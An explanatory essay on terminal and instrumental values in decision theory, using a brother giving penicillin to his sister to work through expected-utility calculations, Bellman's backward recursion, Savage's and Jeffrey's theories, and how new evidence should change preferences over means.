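# Terminal and Instrumental Values, and Whether Rationality Can Require Preferences to Change

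## Wanting something for itself and wanting it as a means

A terminal value is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental value is something an agent values for what the agent expects it to lead to. Decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, relies on this distinction, and so does the philosophy of practical reason, the study of how reasoning bears on what to do. Many people in both fields accept the view, which goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, that reason can correct someone's choice of means but cannot fault their ultimate ends.

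Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, illustrates the distinction with someone who wants chocolate and knows that a supermarket a mile to the south sells it. To drive there, they must get into their car, which requires the keys, so they put the keys in their pocket. Then they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the supermarket, so they take the keys out again and order a chocolate pizza by phone.

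The driver wanted the keys because of the wish for chocolate and several means-end beliefs, which are beliefs that one thing brings about another or makes it more likely. Having the keys, sitting in the car and arriving at the shop were intermediate outcomes, events on the way from an act to what the agent terminally values. When the driver stopped believing that the shop had chocolate, the driver no longer had a reason to want any of these outcomes, so nobody had to argue the driver out of wanting the keys. The wish for chocolate remained, and the driver looked for another way to satisfy it.

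If we ask why the driver wants chocolate, the answer may be the pleasure of eating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) applies the same questioning to why helping people in need is good. Helping is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good, perhaps, because it pleases them. Eventually the only answer left is that the thing is simply good. The argument is that if one thing gets its goodness from a second, and the second from a third, the chain must end in something whose goodness doesn't come from anything else.

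That argument assumes that the chain neither goes on forever nor loops back on itself. The philosopher Monroe Beardsley rejected its conclusion and held that all value is extrinsic, meaning derived from something else. He argued in part that nobody could ever know that a thing had underived value. The reply in the entry is that some things might have it even if nobody could know. A claim about what an agent wants also requires less than a claim about what is good, since it is enough that some of the driver's wants do not rest on others.

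### When a terminal value has terrible consequences

As a first attempt, Yudkowsky defines instrumental values as desirable strictly on condition of their expected consequences, and terminal values as desirable without any such condition. In his example, a man wants to give penicillin to his sister, who has flesh-eating pneumonia, because he expects it to cure her. If he expected it to melt her into a puddle, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. His wish that she live doesn't depend on what he expects her survival to bring about.

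Yudkowsky's wish to save his sister does depend on other consequences. If saving her would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, he would withhold the penicillin and "go off and cry for a while". By the simple definition, then, saving her was never a terminal value. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that people who save their sisters do so only because they expect no black hole.

(The case is slightly untidy, because the sister lives on the Earth and would die with everyone else. It works better if the black hole spares her.)

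The definition mistakenly treats a terminal value as an overall judgment about what to do, when it is only one of the considerations that go into that judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes partial from total preferences. A partial preference ranks options in one respect only, as when someone choosing between designs for a building prefers one for its looks and another for its cost. A total preference ranks them all things considered. The brother keeps his partial preference for his sister's survival even though his total preference is the opposite. A terminal value, then, is something that counts in itself toward how good an outcome is for the agent, but that other considerations can outweigh.

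Yudkowsky deals with the black hole by scoring "she recovers and then the Earth is destroyed" as one complete outcome. The two repairs are compatible, since the sister's survival can still affect that score. They don't require the score to be a sum of separate contributions. A sum would need the strong further assumption that how much one consideration matters doesn't depend on how the others turn out, and many people's values probably violate that assumption.

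The brother's tears also suggest that he lost something he valued for itself, even though he chose rightly by his own values. If he withheld penicillin because it would melt his sister, he would not regret withholding it. Regret is only rough evidence, though, because people also grieve over means, such as years of training for a job that no longer exists.

### Valuing one thing in both ways

A person can value the same thing both for itself and for its results. The Philosophers' Magazine contrasts money, which is worthless where there is nothing to buy, with happiness, which has useful effects but would be worth having without them, and then raises the question of which way democracy is good. A citizen might well say both, because she thinks people ought to have a say in how they are governed, whatever the results, and also expects elected governments to be less corrupt. Suppose she then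 learns that corruption tends to be worst in countries with a modest level of democracy, and low both in full democracies and where there is no democracy at all. This weakens her instrumental reason for supporting a country's first steps toward democracy, but she may go on supporting them because she still thinks people ought to have a say.

Some examples of "both an end and a means" don't show that a thing is valued for itself. The University of Hong Kong teaching page *Intrinsic values* counts anything a person desires as one of that person's ends, so owning a dog is both an end and a means to having a companion. In this loose sense, the chocolate buyer's car keys are also an end. Whether someone values owning the dog terminally depends on whether they would still want it at all if the dog turned out to be no company.

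People often cannot tell whether they want something for itself or as a means. English uses the same word, "want," for saving a sister and for giving her the penicillin that would save her, and Yudkowsky adds that "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" do not feel like different kinds of belief. Someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may take a moment to notice that reducing crime is itself a means to protecting people's lives and happiness. An opponent who thinks a ban would increase crime shares that aim but disagrees about what a ban would do. Yet Yudkowsky observes that people in such arguments easily come to believe the other side has monstrous values.

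### What people value and what is valuable

The driver, the brother and the citizen are examples of what somebody values. Whether a thing is worth valuing is a separate question. A thing can be valuable even if nobody values it. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, points out that penicillin was a valuable means of curing disease for millennia before anyone knew of it. People can also value a thing in a way that doesn't match the value it has, as when a miser values money for its own sake although its value is only instrumental.

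Korsgaard (1996) addresses a related confusion in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983. She argues that "intrinsic" and "instrumental" value, which philosophers had commonly opposed to each other, belong to two different distinctions. One is between final goods, which people value as ends, and instrumental goods, which they value as means. The other is between intrinsic goods, which have their goodness in themselves, and extrinsic goods, which get it from some other source.

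On the older view, as Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen explain in *A Distinction in Value* (1999), valuing something for its own sake just meant valuing it for its internal properties. The philosopher Shelly Kagan challenges this view with the example of the pen that Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. He suggests that the pen may be good for its own sake, even though what makes it special is its history, which a physically identical pen would lack.

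Langton accepts the two contrasts but finds a gap in them. Rudolph values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, neither purely for itself nor for its effects, so the ring is neither an end nor a means. Valuing something for the sake of something else therefore covers more than valuing it instrumentally, which depends on results. The ring also shows that a change in belief can undo a value even when no means has failed. If Rudolph learned that a jeweller had swapped his ring for a copy, he would presumably care much less about the one on his finger.

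When a wish disappears along with a means-end belief, as in the car keys example, that is good evidence that the wish was instrumental, but not proof. Korsgaard points out that people value some luxurious instruments for their own sakes, but only on condition that they are useful. A gorgeously enamelled frying pan might be one. If its owner stops caring about it on finding that it is no good for cooking, that looks just like the driver putting back the keys. But the pan was more than a means to dinner, since the owner would not have swapped it for a plain pan that cooked equally well.

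The rival vocabularies line up roughly as follows.

| Who uses the terms | Word for ends | Word for means | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | terminal | instrumental | Both words describe what an agent wants |
| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on value | intrinsic | extrinsic | "Extrinsic" also covers cases like the ring |
| Korsgaard | final | instrumental | "Intrinsic" and "extrinsic" concern the source of goodness |
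| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on preferences | intrinsic | extrinsic | The words describe preferences, not goods |
| Milton Rokeach's Value Survey | terminal | instrumental | "Instrumental" values are modes of conduct |

Other writers say "ultimate" or "fundamental" for terminal, and *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives "terminal" as another name for "intrinsic". "Terminal" has the advantage of leaving open where a thing's value comes from. The last row of the table is the most likely to mislead. Rokeach, a social psychologist, asked people to rank 18 terminal values, which are end-states such as a world at peace, and then 18 instrumental values, which are ways of behaving such as honesty, courage and politeness. Honesty is therefore on his instrumental list even for people who value it for its own sake.

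### Preference, utility and two meanings of "rational"

Decision theorists mostly speak of preferences. A preference is a person's ranking of one thing above another. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the person expects something to happen. A utility is a number for how much the person values a complete outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Economists once used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure, but it now represents whatever the person cares about. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

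Distinguishing the value of outcomes from the value of acts helps answer an old argument that everyone is selfish. According to that argument, a mother who helps her son really wants the happy belief that he is doing well. But she might die pushing him out of the path of a truck, which would not make her happy. The defender of selfishness then replies that she must have attached a feeling of importance to the decision. Yudkowsky objects that this changes the subject from which outcomes she values to why one act ranked highest for her when she chose. If she acts to bring about a future in which her son is alive, then what she values is his life, not necessarily her own state of mind.

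"Rational" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) distinguishes coherence, which is how well a person's attitudes and actions fit together, from what the person has reason to do. Suppose a woman wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of her holds gin, when it actually holds petrol. Her intention to mix the contents with tonic fits what she wants and believes, but if reasons depend on the actual facts, she has no reason to mix that drink.

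In that case, a true belief would fix the problem. It would not help in the entry's other case, which involves a madman. His strongest desire, for its own sake, is to set off a nuclear war, and he knows that intending to press a certain button will do it. His intention is coherent and his belief is true. Philosophers who think reasons come from a person's desires have to say that he ought to intend to press the button. Those who think reasons come from what is independently worth pursuing can deny this. The distinction between coherence and reasons does not settle who is right.

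Standard decision theory requires only coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes it as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable in a given situation. Thoma, in a survey chapter, reports that many people read the theory's requirements as spelling out what it is to take the appropriate means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. The theory doesn't assess the madman's desire because its scope was chosen to exclude such questions, and it is a further claim that there is nothing to assess.

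Three claims tend to travel together under Hume's name:

1. The instrumental value of a thing for an agent depends on what the agent believes.
2. An agent's preferences over means ought to change when the relevant beliefs change.
3. Terminal values are not answerable to reason at all.

These three claims are separate. Someone who hears about the earthquake and still wants to drive to the shop for chocolate is not a counterexample to the claim about belief, because by her own beliefs the trip no longer serves any purpose. She may be violating the claim about how her preferences ought to change, but that claim needs its own defence, including an account of what is wrong with her preference besides the wasted petrol. The claim about terminal values does not follow from the other two, because reason could govern some ends as well as the choice of means.

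## How the value of an intermediate outcome is calculated

The claim that instrumental value depends on belief can be put into numbers. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky describes an idealised decision-maker with only four parts and applies it to the sister with pneumonia:

- a list of outcomes: the sister lives, or the sister dies
- a list of actions: give her penicillin, or don't
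- a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome: 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies
- a conditional probability function, which gives the chance of each outcome on the supposition that the agent takes a given action: she lives with probability 0.9 if she gets the drug and 0.3 if she doesn't

The expected utility of giving penicillin is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.9. The expected utility of withholding it is 0.3. The decision-maker takes the action with the higher expected utility, which is giving the sister penicillin.

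The utilities 1 and 0 only set the scale. Adding 10 to both, or doubling both, would not change the ranking of the two actions. This scale is convenient because expected utility then equals the chance of survival.

Yudkowsky treats the utilities of outcomes and the expected utilities of actions as separate types, like data types in a programming language that cannot convert one into the other.

The brother's terminal value is in the utility function. His instrumental values don't appear anywhere, because actions lead straight to outcomes, with nothing in between for him to value. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who throws a rock to knock an apple off a branch. A single probability that the throw ends with an apple on the ground covers both the rock's flight and the blow to the branch. The decision-maker can still choose correctly, as long as somebody has already worked out that probability.

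### Putting the infection back in

Penicillin saves the sister by clearing her infection, so the natural event to add is "infection cleared". Yudkowsky gives no probabilities for it, but the following are consistent with his figures. The infection clears with probability 0.9 if she gets the drug and 0.15 if she doesn't. She survives with probability 0.98 if it clears and 0.18 if it persists.

To find her chance of survival with the drug, we add up the two ways she can survive:

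- the infection clears and she lives: 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882
- the infection persists and she lives anyway: 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018

The total is 0.9. Without the drug, the total is 0.15 × 0.98 + 0.85 × 0.18 = 0.147 + 0.153 = 0.3. The longer calculation therefore gives the same expected utilities and the same choice as before.

The calculation also gives a value for the intermediate outcome, clearing the infection. Expected utility is 0.98 if the infection clears and 0.18 if it doesn't, so clearing it is worth the difference, 0.80. The drug raises the probability of clearing the infection by 0.75, so the drug is worth 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. This equals the difference between the expected utility with the drug (0.9) and without it (0.3).

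In general, if *e* is an event and *o* stands for each possible outcome in turn, then:

V(*e*) = the sum over all outcomes of P(*o* given *e*) × U(*o*)

Instrumental value of *e* = V(*e*) − V(not *e*)

The second line assumes that the agent doesn't value *e* for itself and that the probabilities reflect what *e* would bring about.

Multiplying 0.75 by 0.80 works only if the drug affects survival solely through the infection. Once we know whether the infection has cleared, learning whether she had the drug must not change our estimate of her chances. Suppose penicillin also carries a 2% risk of a fatal allergic reaction, whether or not the infection clears. Her chance of survival with the drug falls to 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882, and the drug is worth 0.582 instead of 0.60. The value of clearing the infection now depends on whether the patient took penicillin. It is still 0.80 without the drug, but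 0.784 with it, because some of the patients who would have been saved by clearing the infection die of the allergy.

The value of a means also depends on the alternative. If the hospital has a second antibiotic that clears the infection with probability 0.85, choosing penicillin instead gains only 0.05 × 0.80, or 0.04. Penicillin is just as effective as before, but the brother now has much less reason to insist on it.

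### Longer chains

Suppose the brother must first ask a doctor for a prescription. Asking gives his sister a 0.8 chance of getting the drug, and she has no chance otherwise. Asking is then worth 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48. We can multiply along the chain like this as long as each event affects the final outcome only through the next one.

Most plans also contain further choices. The mathematician Richard Bellman worked out how to deal with them. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, considers processes in which someone makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the state of things, in order to make the final state as good as possible. His principle of optimality is that, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions in a best plan must themselves be the best ones for the state that the first decision produced. This lets us calculate values backwards from the end:

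V(final state) = U(final state)

V(earlier state) = the highest, over the available actions, of the average V of the next state

The average weights the value of each possible next state by its probability given the action. In the sister's case, we start with 1 for life and 0 for death. One step back, the value is 0.98 if the infection has cleared and 0.18 if it persists. One step before that, the brother has the drug. Giving it gets 0.9 and leaving it in the cupboard gets 0.3, so having the drug gets the higher value, 0.9. Before that, he can ask for the prescription, which gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, or not ask, which gets 0.3.

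Only the last state had a utility of its own. Every other number in the calculation is an instrumental value, worked out from the numbers one step later without considering the whole future again.

Working backwards can take far less work than listing every possible sequence of decisions and comparing them all, which Bellman observes soon becomes impractical. With ten decisions and four options each time, there are more than a million sequences. If there are only twenty possible states at each stage, working backwards takes 800 evaluations, one for each option in each state at each stage. When chance affects the results, listing is even less practical, because a complete plan must specify what to do in every state that might arise.

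The recursion assumes that the agent will choose well later. Having the drug is worth 0.9 only if the brother will give it. If he is squeamish about needles and would leave it in the cupboard, having it adds nothing to the 0.3. The value of money and other general-purpose means likewise depends on what their owner would do with them. In *Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) makes a related point about lotteries. He observes that a cash prize is an opportunity to choose among many purchases, and suggests representing the whole set by the best one in it.

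### Counting each value once

Adding the 0.80 value of clearing the infection to the utility of every outcome in which it clears would count the sister's survival twice, once when she survives and again in advance, when the infection clears. The expected utility of giving the drug would become 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 1.62, and that of withholding it 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.42. The difference would be 1.20, twice what it should be.

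With these two options the error does no harm, because penicillin still scores higher. But suppose the hospital also offers intensive care that keeps her alive with probability 0.95 but leaves the chance of clearing the infection at 0.15. This is the best option, since penicillin keeps her alive with probability 0.9. With the double counting, however, intensive care scores 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 1.07, against 1.62 for penicillin. A brother who reasoned this way would choose penicillin and lower his sister's chance of living from 0.95 to 0.9.

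The error also grows with the number of steps described. If the brother added a bonus for getting the prescription, another for the injection and another for the cleared infection, he would count her survival four times. A roundabout plan could then score higher than a direct one merely because it had more steps.

An intermediate event can have terminal value too, and then the utility function has to include it. Suppose the brother also wants his sister to be free of the infection for its own sake, because it is painful, and that this adds 0.1 to the utility of any outcome in which it clears. There are now four outcomes to score instead of two:

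| | She lives | She dies |
|---|---|---|
| Infection clears | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Infection persists | 1 | 0 |

Expected utility is 1.08 if the infection clears and 0.18 if it doesn't. Clearing it is therefore worth 0.90, of which 0.10 is terminal and 0.80 instrumental. The drug is worth 0.75 × 0.90, or 0.675.

The value divides this neatly only because the relief from pain adds the same amount whether or not she lives. If the brother cares about relief only if she lives, the utility of the top right outcome drops to 0, and clearing the infection is worth 0.98 × 1.1 − 0.18 × 1 = 0.898. This total is still definite, but there is more than one way to divide it. We can count the higher chance of survival as worth 0.80 and the relief as worth 0.098, or we can count them as worth 0.88 and 0.018. The first way counts relief for everyone who survives after the infection clears, and the second only for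 those who would have survived anyway. The brother's values don't determine which is right, and his decision doesn't depend on it.

*Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard approach in decision theory as assigning a numerical reward to each end state and sometimes to intermediate states. The reward reflects how attractive a state is to the agent, regardless of whether the agent can reach it or what would follow from it. In this sense, a person with a terminal illness can still prefer to be healthy. Expected utility then captures the preferences that depend on beliefs.

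One of Bellman's examples has rewards before the final step. A delicate machine digs a fixed fraction of the gold in a mine, unless it breaks, in which case it digs nothing and can't be repaired. Suppose there is one mine with 100 ounces, the machine takes half of what is left, it works with probability 0.8 each time, and there is time to use it twice. After a successful first dig, the owner has 50 ounces and an intact machine. The gold is a reward already received, while the machine's value of 0.8 × 25 = 20 ounces is entirely instrumental. Before the first dig, the machine is worth 0.8 × (50 + 20) = 56 ounces. After the second dig, even an intact machine is worth nothing because there is no time to use it again.

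### Savage's theory and Jeffrey's

The four-part system is a simplified version of a theory that Savage published in 1954. In his theory, a state is a way the world might be, a consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. The person has a utility for each consequence and a probability for each state. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its consequences in each state, weighted by the probabilities of those states.

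The sister's case can be set out in Savage's way if we assume that penicillin never kills anyone who would have lived without it:

| | She would live either way (0.3) | She would live only with the drug (0.6) | She would die either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give penicillin | lives | lives | dies |
| Withhold it | lives | dies | dies |

The expected utilities are again 0.9 and 0.3, and the drug's advantage of 0.60 is the probability of the middle column.

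"Infection cleared" does not appear in the table. It can't be a consequence unless the brother cares about it for itself, and it can't be a state because giving the drug changes its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory explains that Savage's theory needs states whose probabilities don't depend on the act. For someone deciding whether to quit smoking, the states must be different ways the smoker's body is disposed to react to smoking, rather than different lengths of life.

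Savage classes owning an instrumental good as an act rather than a consequence. In one of his examples, a person going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. Someone who preferred to own the suit would presumably switch to the racket on learning that the picnic would not be near water, and Savage wants preferences among consequences to survive that sort of news. The consequences are therefore experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach fiddling with a new racket while the friends swim.

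He then makes it an axiom that learning an event has occurred can neither create nor reverse a preference among consequences. This effectively separates terminal from instrumental value. If information about the world would reverse an agent's preference between two things, those things are not consequences in Savage's sense, and the agent should value them by their expected utility.

Savage admits that nobody can follow the theory to the letter, because that would mean choosing a single policy for the rest of one's life, covering every contingency. He calls this "utterly ridiculous" and thinks that even planning a picnic this way is beyond human powers. People instead deal with "small worlds", which are simplified decisions that leave out most of the future. For example, a man called Jones may choose between a sedan, a convertible and a thousand dollars as if each were a definite enjoyment,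 though how much he will enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm. A consequence in the small world is really an act in the larger one, and its utility is an expected value.

So even in Savage's theory, a number labelled "utility" may turn out to be a stored expected utility. The line between the two is sharp within any one model of a decision, but a more detailed model may put it somewhere else. (Whether there is a right place for it depends on how one should describe outcomes, which is a problem of its own.)

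The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose theory dates from 1965, did not draw the line at all. In his theory, acts, states and consequences are all propositions, and a single function gives the desirability of each. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the different ways it could be true, each weighted by its probability given that the proposition is true:

Des(*p*) = the sum over the ways *p* could be true of Des(*way*) × P(*way* given *p*)

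If the infection clears, the sister has a 0.98 probability of living, which has desirability 1, and a 0.02 probability of dying, which has desirability 0, so the desirability of its clearing is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98. This matches the earlier figure, but "she lives" and "the infection clears" now both have desirabilities. We could break "she lives" down into living in good health and living with damaged lungs, and then its desirability would also be an average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the items in the formula need not be ultimate outcomes at any stage. According to the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, whoever applies Jeffrey's theory draws the distinctions between acts, states and consequences.

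Jeffrey's theory has an advantage over Savage's in describing what people value. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), point out that an applicant may want a university to be disposed to accept her, apart from any decision about whether to apply. Jeffrey's theory can represent this wish, but Savage's can't because it doesn't include preferences over states. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an online essay comparing the two theories, adds that Savage's framework requires an agent to rank acts she considers impossible, such as making a nuclear attack depend on a coin toss.

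However, desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be, which is not quite the same as instrumental value. Suppose a perfectly accurate laboratory test shows whether the sister's infection has cleared. The desirability of a clean report is 0.98 and that of a bad one is 0.18, the same 0.80 difference as for the infection. But the report does nothing to keep her alive. We need to know what causes what to distinguish the report, which is only a sign that she will survive, from the cleared infection, which is a means to her survival. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* explains that Jeffrey's framework can accommodate this distinction. An agent who follows evidential decision theory chooses the act with the highest desirability, while one who follows causal decision theory uses probabilities for what would happen if she intervened to perform the act.

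Jeffrey's theory can also be modified to restore the distinction between terminal and instrumental value. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a proposal by the philosopher Richard Bradley that treats the desirabilities of single possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, as fundamental. The desirability of every other proposition follows from these together with the probabilities. The proposal fits awkwardly with the theorem that usually underpins Jeffrey's theory, because the theorem requires that every proposition can be divided into more specific ones, which leaves no smallest propositions to start from. However, Jeffrey's formula works without that requirement.

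A more serious difficulty is that nobody stores preferences over complete worlds in their head. Strohmaier and Messerli therefore prefer to call a preference fundamental if the person's other preferences neither produce nor justify it. This seems closer to what people ordinarily mean by wanting something for its own sake, but it relies on facts about the person's mind that are not in Savage's or Jeffrey's formula.

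### Where the shortcut breaks down

Yudkowsky regards instrumental value as purely an aid to efficient planning. If an event B tends to lead to C no matter how B comes about, a planner who wants C can first look for a way to get from B to C, then for an act that leads to B. The planner can attach a value to B and stop thinking about C. If B doesn't reliably lead to C, the planner should discard that value and calculate the expected utility of the whole plan.

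Yudkowsky's example is a driver who needs to get past the car door on the way to the supermarket. The driver shouldn't rip the door off with a steam shovel, because the value of getting past the door was calculated from the usual ways of doing so, which leave the car fit to drive. Yudkowsky uses a programmers' term for this, calling instrumental value a "leaky abstraction", a simplification that sometimes fails because of details it was supposed to hide.

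The stored value can fail here in two ways. The steam shovel might wreck the car, and then being in the car would no longer get anyone to the supermarket. Or the car might still run, and the driver would get the chocolate but end up with a ruined car. In that case the means still works, but the stored value omits a side effect that matters more than chocolate.

The same can happen with the infection. Suppose a huge dose of a toxic drug would certainly clear it but leave the sister only a 0.05 chance of surviving, which is worse than doing nothing. A brother relying on the stored figure of 0.98 for "infection cleared" would still think the drug better than penicillin, which clears the infection only nine times in ten. The 0.98 figure held for patients whose infections cleared on their own or with penicillin, so it doesn't apply to the toxic drug.

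Nobody can recalculate every value constantly, so a sensible planner uses stored values for routine cases and checks them when a plan is unusual. (Habits may store values similarly, and can go wrong for the same reason.) Extreme plans deserve particular suspicion, because a search for the surest way to bring about B tends to turn up methods that nobody considered when deciding that B was useful.

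Yudkowsky thinks that people forget this when they discuss values in the abstract. They suppose that someone who calls B good because it leads to C must keep pursuing B even when C is out of reach. An agent whose only terminal value was to leave as many descendants as possible would eat because starving creatures leave few descendants, just as drivers open car doors without having a terminal value for opening them. But people suppose that such an agent would starve unless it also valued eating for its own sake.

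But he goes too far in calling instrumental value purely an aid to planning. If the brother is abroad and can do nothing for his sister, he has no plan to make, yet he badly wants the infection to clear because he expects her to live if it does. The difference of 0.80 describes how much its clearing matters to him, even though he will never use that number to choose anything. The difference would fall to zero if he became convinced that the infection was harmless and that something else was making her ill.

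## How new information changes preferences over means

Suppose the hospital laboratory tells the brother that the bacteria in his sister's lungs are resistant to penicillin. A minute ago he wanted to give her the drug, and now there seems to be no point. We can set out the argument that his preference should change in five steps:

1. The brother prefers giving penicillin to withholding it only because he wants his sister to live and believes that penicillin makes this more likely.
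2. The laboratory's report gives him good reason to drop that belief.
3. The report doesn't change how much he wants her to live.
4. A preference that rests only on a terminal value and a means-end belief should follow that value and that belief as they now stand.
5. So he should stop preferring to give penicillin.

The word "only" matters because if the brother had also promised their mother that he would give the drug, some of his preference for giving it would remain. He plausibly still wants his sister to live just as much, since a report about bacteria contains nothing about how good her survival would be. The claim that his preference should follow his beliefs and values still needs a philosophical defence.

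In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, Spohn argues that a desire for a means depends on beliefs and changes when they change, and that the change in desire is as rational as the change in belief. This version is weaker than the five-step argument because it implies that the brother's change of mind is rational, but not that he would be irrational if he failed to make it.

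Information can create a preference as well as remove one. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine offering someone a choice between two lottery tickets. The person doesn't care which they get until they learn that the ticket on the left is the winning one. The person wanted a winning ticket all along and has only learned which ticket that is.

### The penicillin case after new information

In the original case, the sister's chance of living was 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. If the infection is certainly resistant, the drug does nothing, and her chance is 0.3 either way. The brother should then be indifferent if the drug is free and harmless, and should prefer to withhold it if it costs money or does any harm.

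Suppose the brother learns that his sister is allergic to penicillin and that the reaction would kill her with probability 0.8. Her chance of survival with the drug falls to 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, which is lower than her chance without it. He should now want to keep the drug away from her, even if it is free.

Neither discovery gives him any reason to stop wanting the infection to clear. He would have a reason if the infection turned out to be harmless and something else was making her ill. The table compares these cases. The last row assumes that the other illness leaves her with a 0.3 chance of living, and the last column assumes that she doesn't get penicillin.

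| What the brother learns | Her chance with penicillin | Her chance without it | Value of clearing the infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.80 |
| The infection is certainly resistant | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.80 |
| She has a dangerous allergy | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.80 |
| The infection is harmless | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

News that one link in a chain of means is broken removes the value of everything before that link, unless those things are useful in some other way. The value of anything after the link doesn't change. Resistance breaks the link between the drug and the cleared infection, so only the drug loses its value. If the infection is harmless, the break comes later, and both the drug and the clearing of the infection lose their value. Her survival keeps its utility of 1 in every row. Even if the brother learned that she was certain to die, only the probability of her survival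 would change, not how much he valued it.

Good news can have the same effect. If the infection has already cleared, penicillin is worth nothing to him, although it would have worked.

Most evidence is less than certain. Let *r* be the probability that the infection is resistant, and suppose that the 0.9 figure holds for infections that are not. Then:

Chance with penicillin = 0.3 × *r* + 0.9 × (1 − *r*) = 0.9 − 0.6*r*

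Gain from penicillin = (0.9 − 0.6*r*) − 0.3 = 0.6(1 − *r*)

Suppose also that the treatment has a disutility of 0.06, which means that a gain of six percentage points in his sister's chance of living would be just enough for the brother to accept it. He should prefer to give the drug if 0.6(1 − *r*) is greater than 0.06. The two are equal when *r* is 0.9, and above that he should prefer to withhold it.

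The value of the drug therefore falls steadily as resistance becomes more likely, but the preference flips at a single point. Suppose the brother initially thinks the chance of resistance is 0.2. A laboratory test flags 95% of resistant infections but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 patients like his sister, 200 have resistant infections, and the test flags 190 of them. It also flags 40 of the remaining 800. If the test flags the sister's infection, the chance that it is resistant is therefore 190 out of 230, or about 0.83. The drug still offers a gain of about 0.10, so he should give it.

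If a second, independent test also indicates resistance, its probability rises to about 0.99. The gain from giving the drug then falls below 0.01, so he should withhold it.

So the conclusion of the five-step argument needs a qualification. Relevant evidence should change how much the brother values the means, but it should change his choice only if he comes to value the means less than the best alternative. Someone who still prefers a treatment after hearing bad news about it may have taken the news fully into account.

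### Jeffrey's model

The calculations so far apply a general rule. Jeffrey (1977), in *A note on the kinematics of preference*, proposed a model of what happens to preferences when someone becomes certain of a proposition *A*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences presents it, the new desirability of anything is the old desirability of having it together with *A*:

New Des(*X*) = old Des(*A* and *X*)

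Schwarz shows why this holds in *A note on the scaling of desirability*. The desirability of *X* is the average value of the possible worlds in which *X* is true, weighted by their probabilities given *X*. An agent who learns *A* conditions on it, adopting the probabilities they previously held on the supposition that *A* is true. The values of the worlds stay the same. The new desirability of *X* is therefore the average value of the worlds in which both *A* and *X* are true, weighted by their old probabilities given both, which is the old desirability of "*A* and *X*".

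For the brother, *X* is giving penicillin and *A* is that the infection is resistant. Before he heard from the laboratory, giving penicillin to a patient with a resistant infection already had a desirability of 0.3. After he learned that the infection was resistant, 0.3 became the desirability of giving penicillin.

In this model, when an agent learns something, a preference it already held conditionally becomes unconditional. Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, gives the example of a dinner guest who would rather bring white wine if the hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. The guest phones to ask, then adopts whichever preference fits the answer. The preference for white wine given fish is the same before and after the call. Bradley proves that if an agent satisfies the usual axioms and its conditional preferences stay fixed, its new preferences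 must be the ones that conditioning produces.

The model therefore doesn't prove that terminal values survive new information. It assumes this by holding the values of worlds fixed, and then works out what follows for everything else. (Whether information can explain every change of preference is a further question.)

Bradley's own formula subtracts the old desirability of *A*, so anything the agent already knows counts as zero. Suppose two independent pieces of good luck are each worth $5 to someone. If they already have the first, they should pay $5 for the second, not the $10 the two are worth together. Schwarz points out that the two formulas differ only in scale, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Subtracting the same amount from every option doesn't change their order.

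### Evidence that falls short of certainty

Sometimes a person has no proposition to be certain of. Suppose a doctor reads out the laboratory result over a bad phone line, and the brother thinks he heard "resistant" but isn't sure. Jeffrey's more general rule for such cases says that if the probabilities of a set of exclusive possibilities change, the agent should keep their old probabilities *given* each possibility and reweight them:

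New P(*B*) = the sum over the possibilities of old P(*B* given *possibility*) × new P(*possibility*)

Bradley extends this to desirability. Apart from a constant that affects every option equally:

New Des(*X*) = the sum over the possibilities of old Des(*X* and *possibility*) × new P(*possibility* given *X*)

Giving penicillin has a desirability of 0.3 if the infection is resistant and 0.9 if it isn't. If the phone call raises the chance of resistance to 0.7, the new desirability is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.48. The earlier formula, 0.9 − 0.6*r*, gives the same result because it is a case of this rule.

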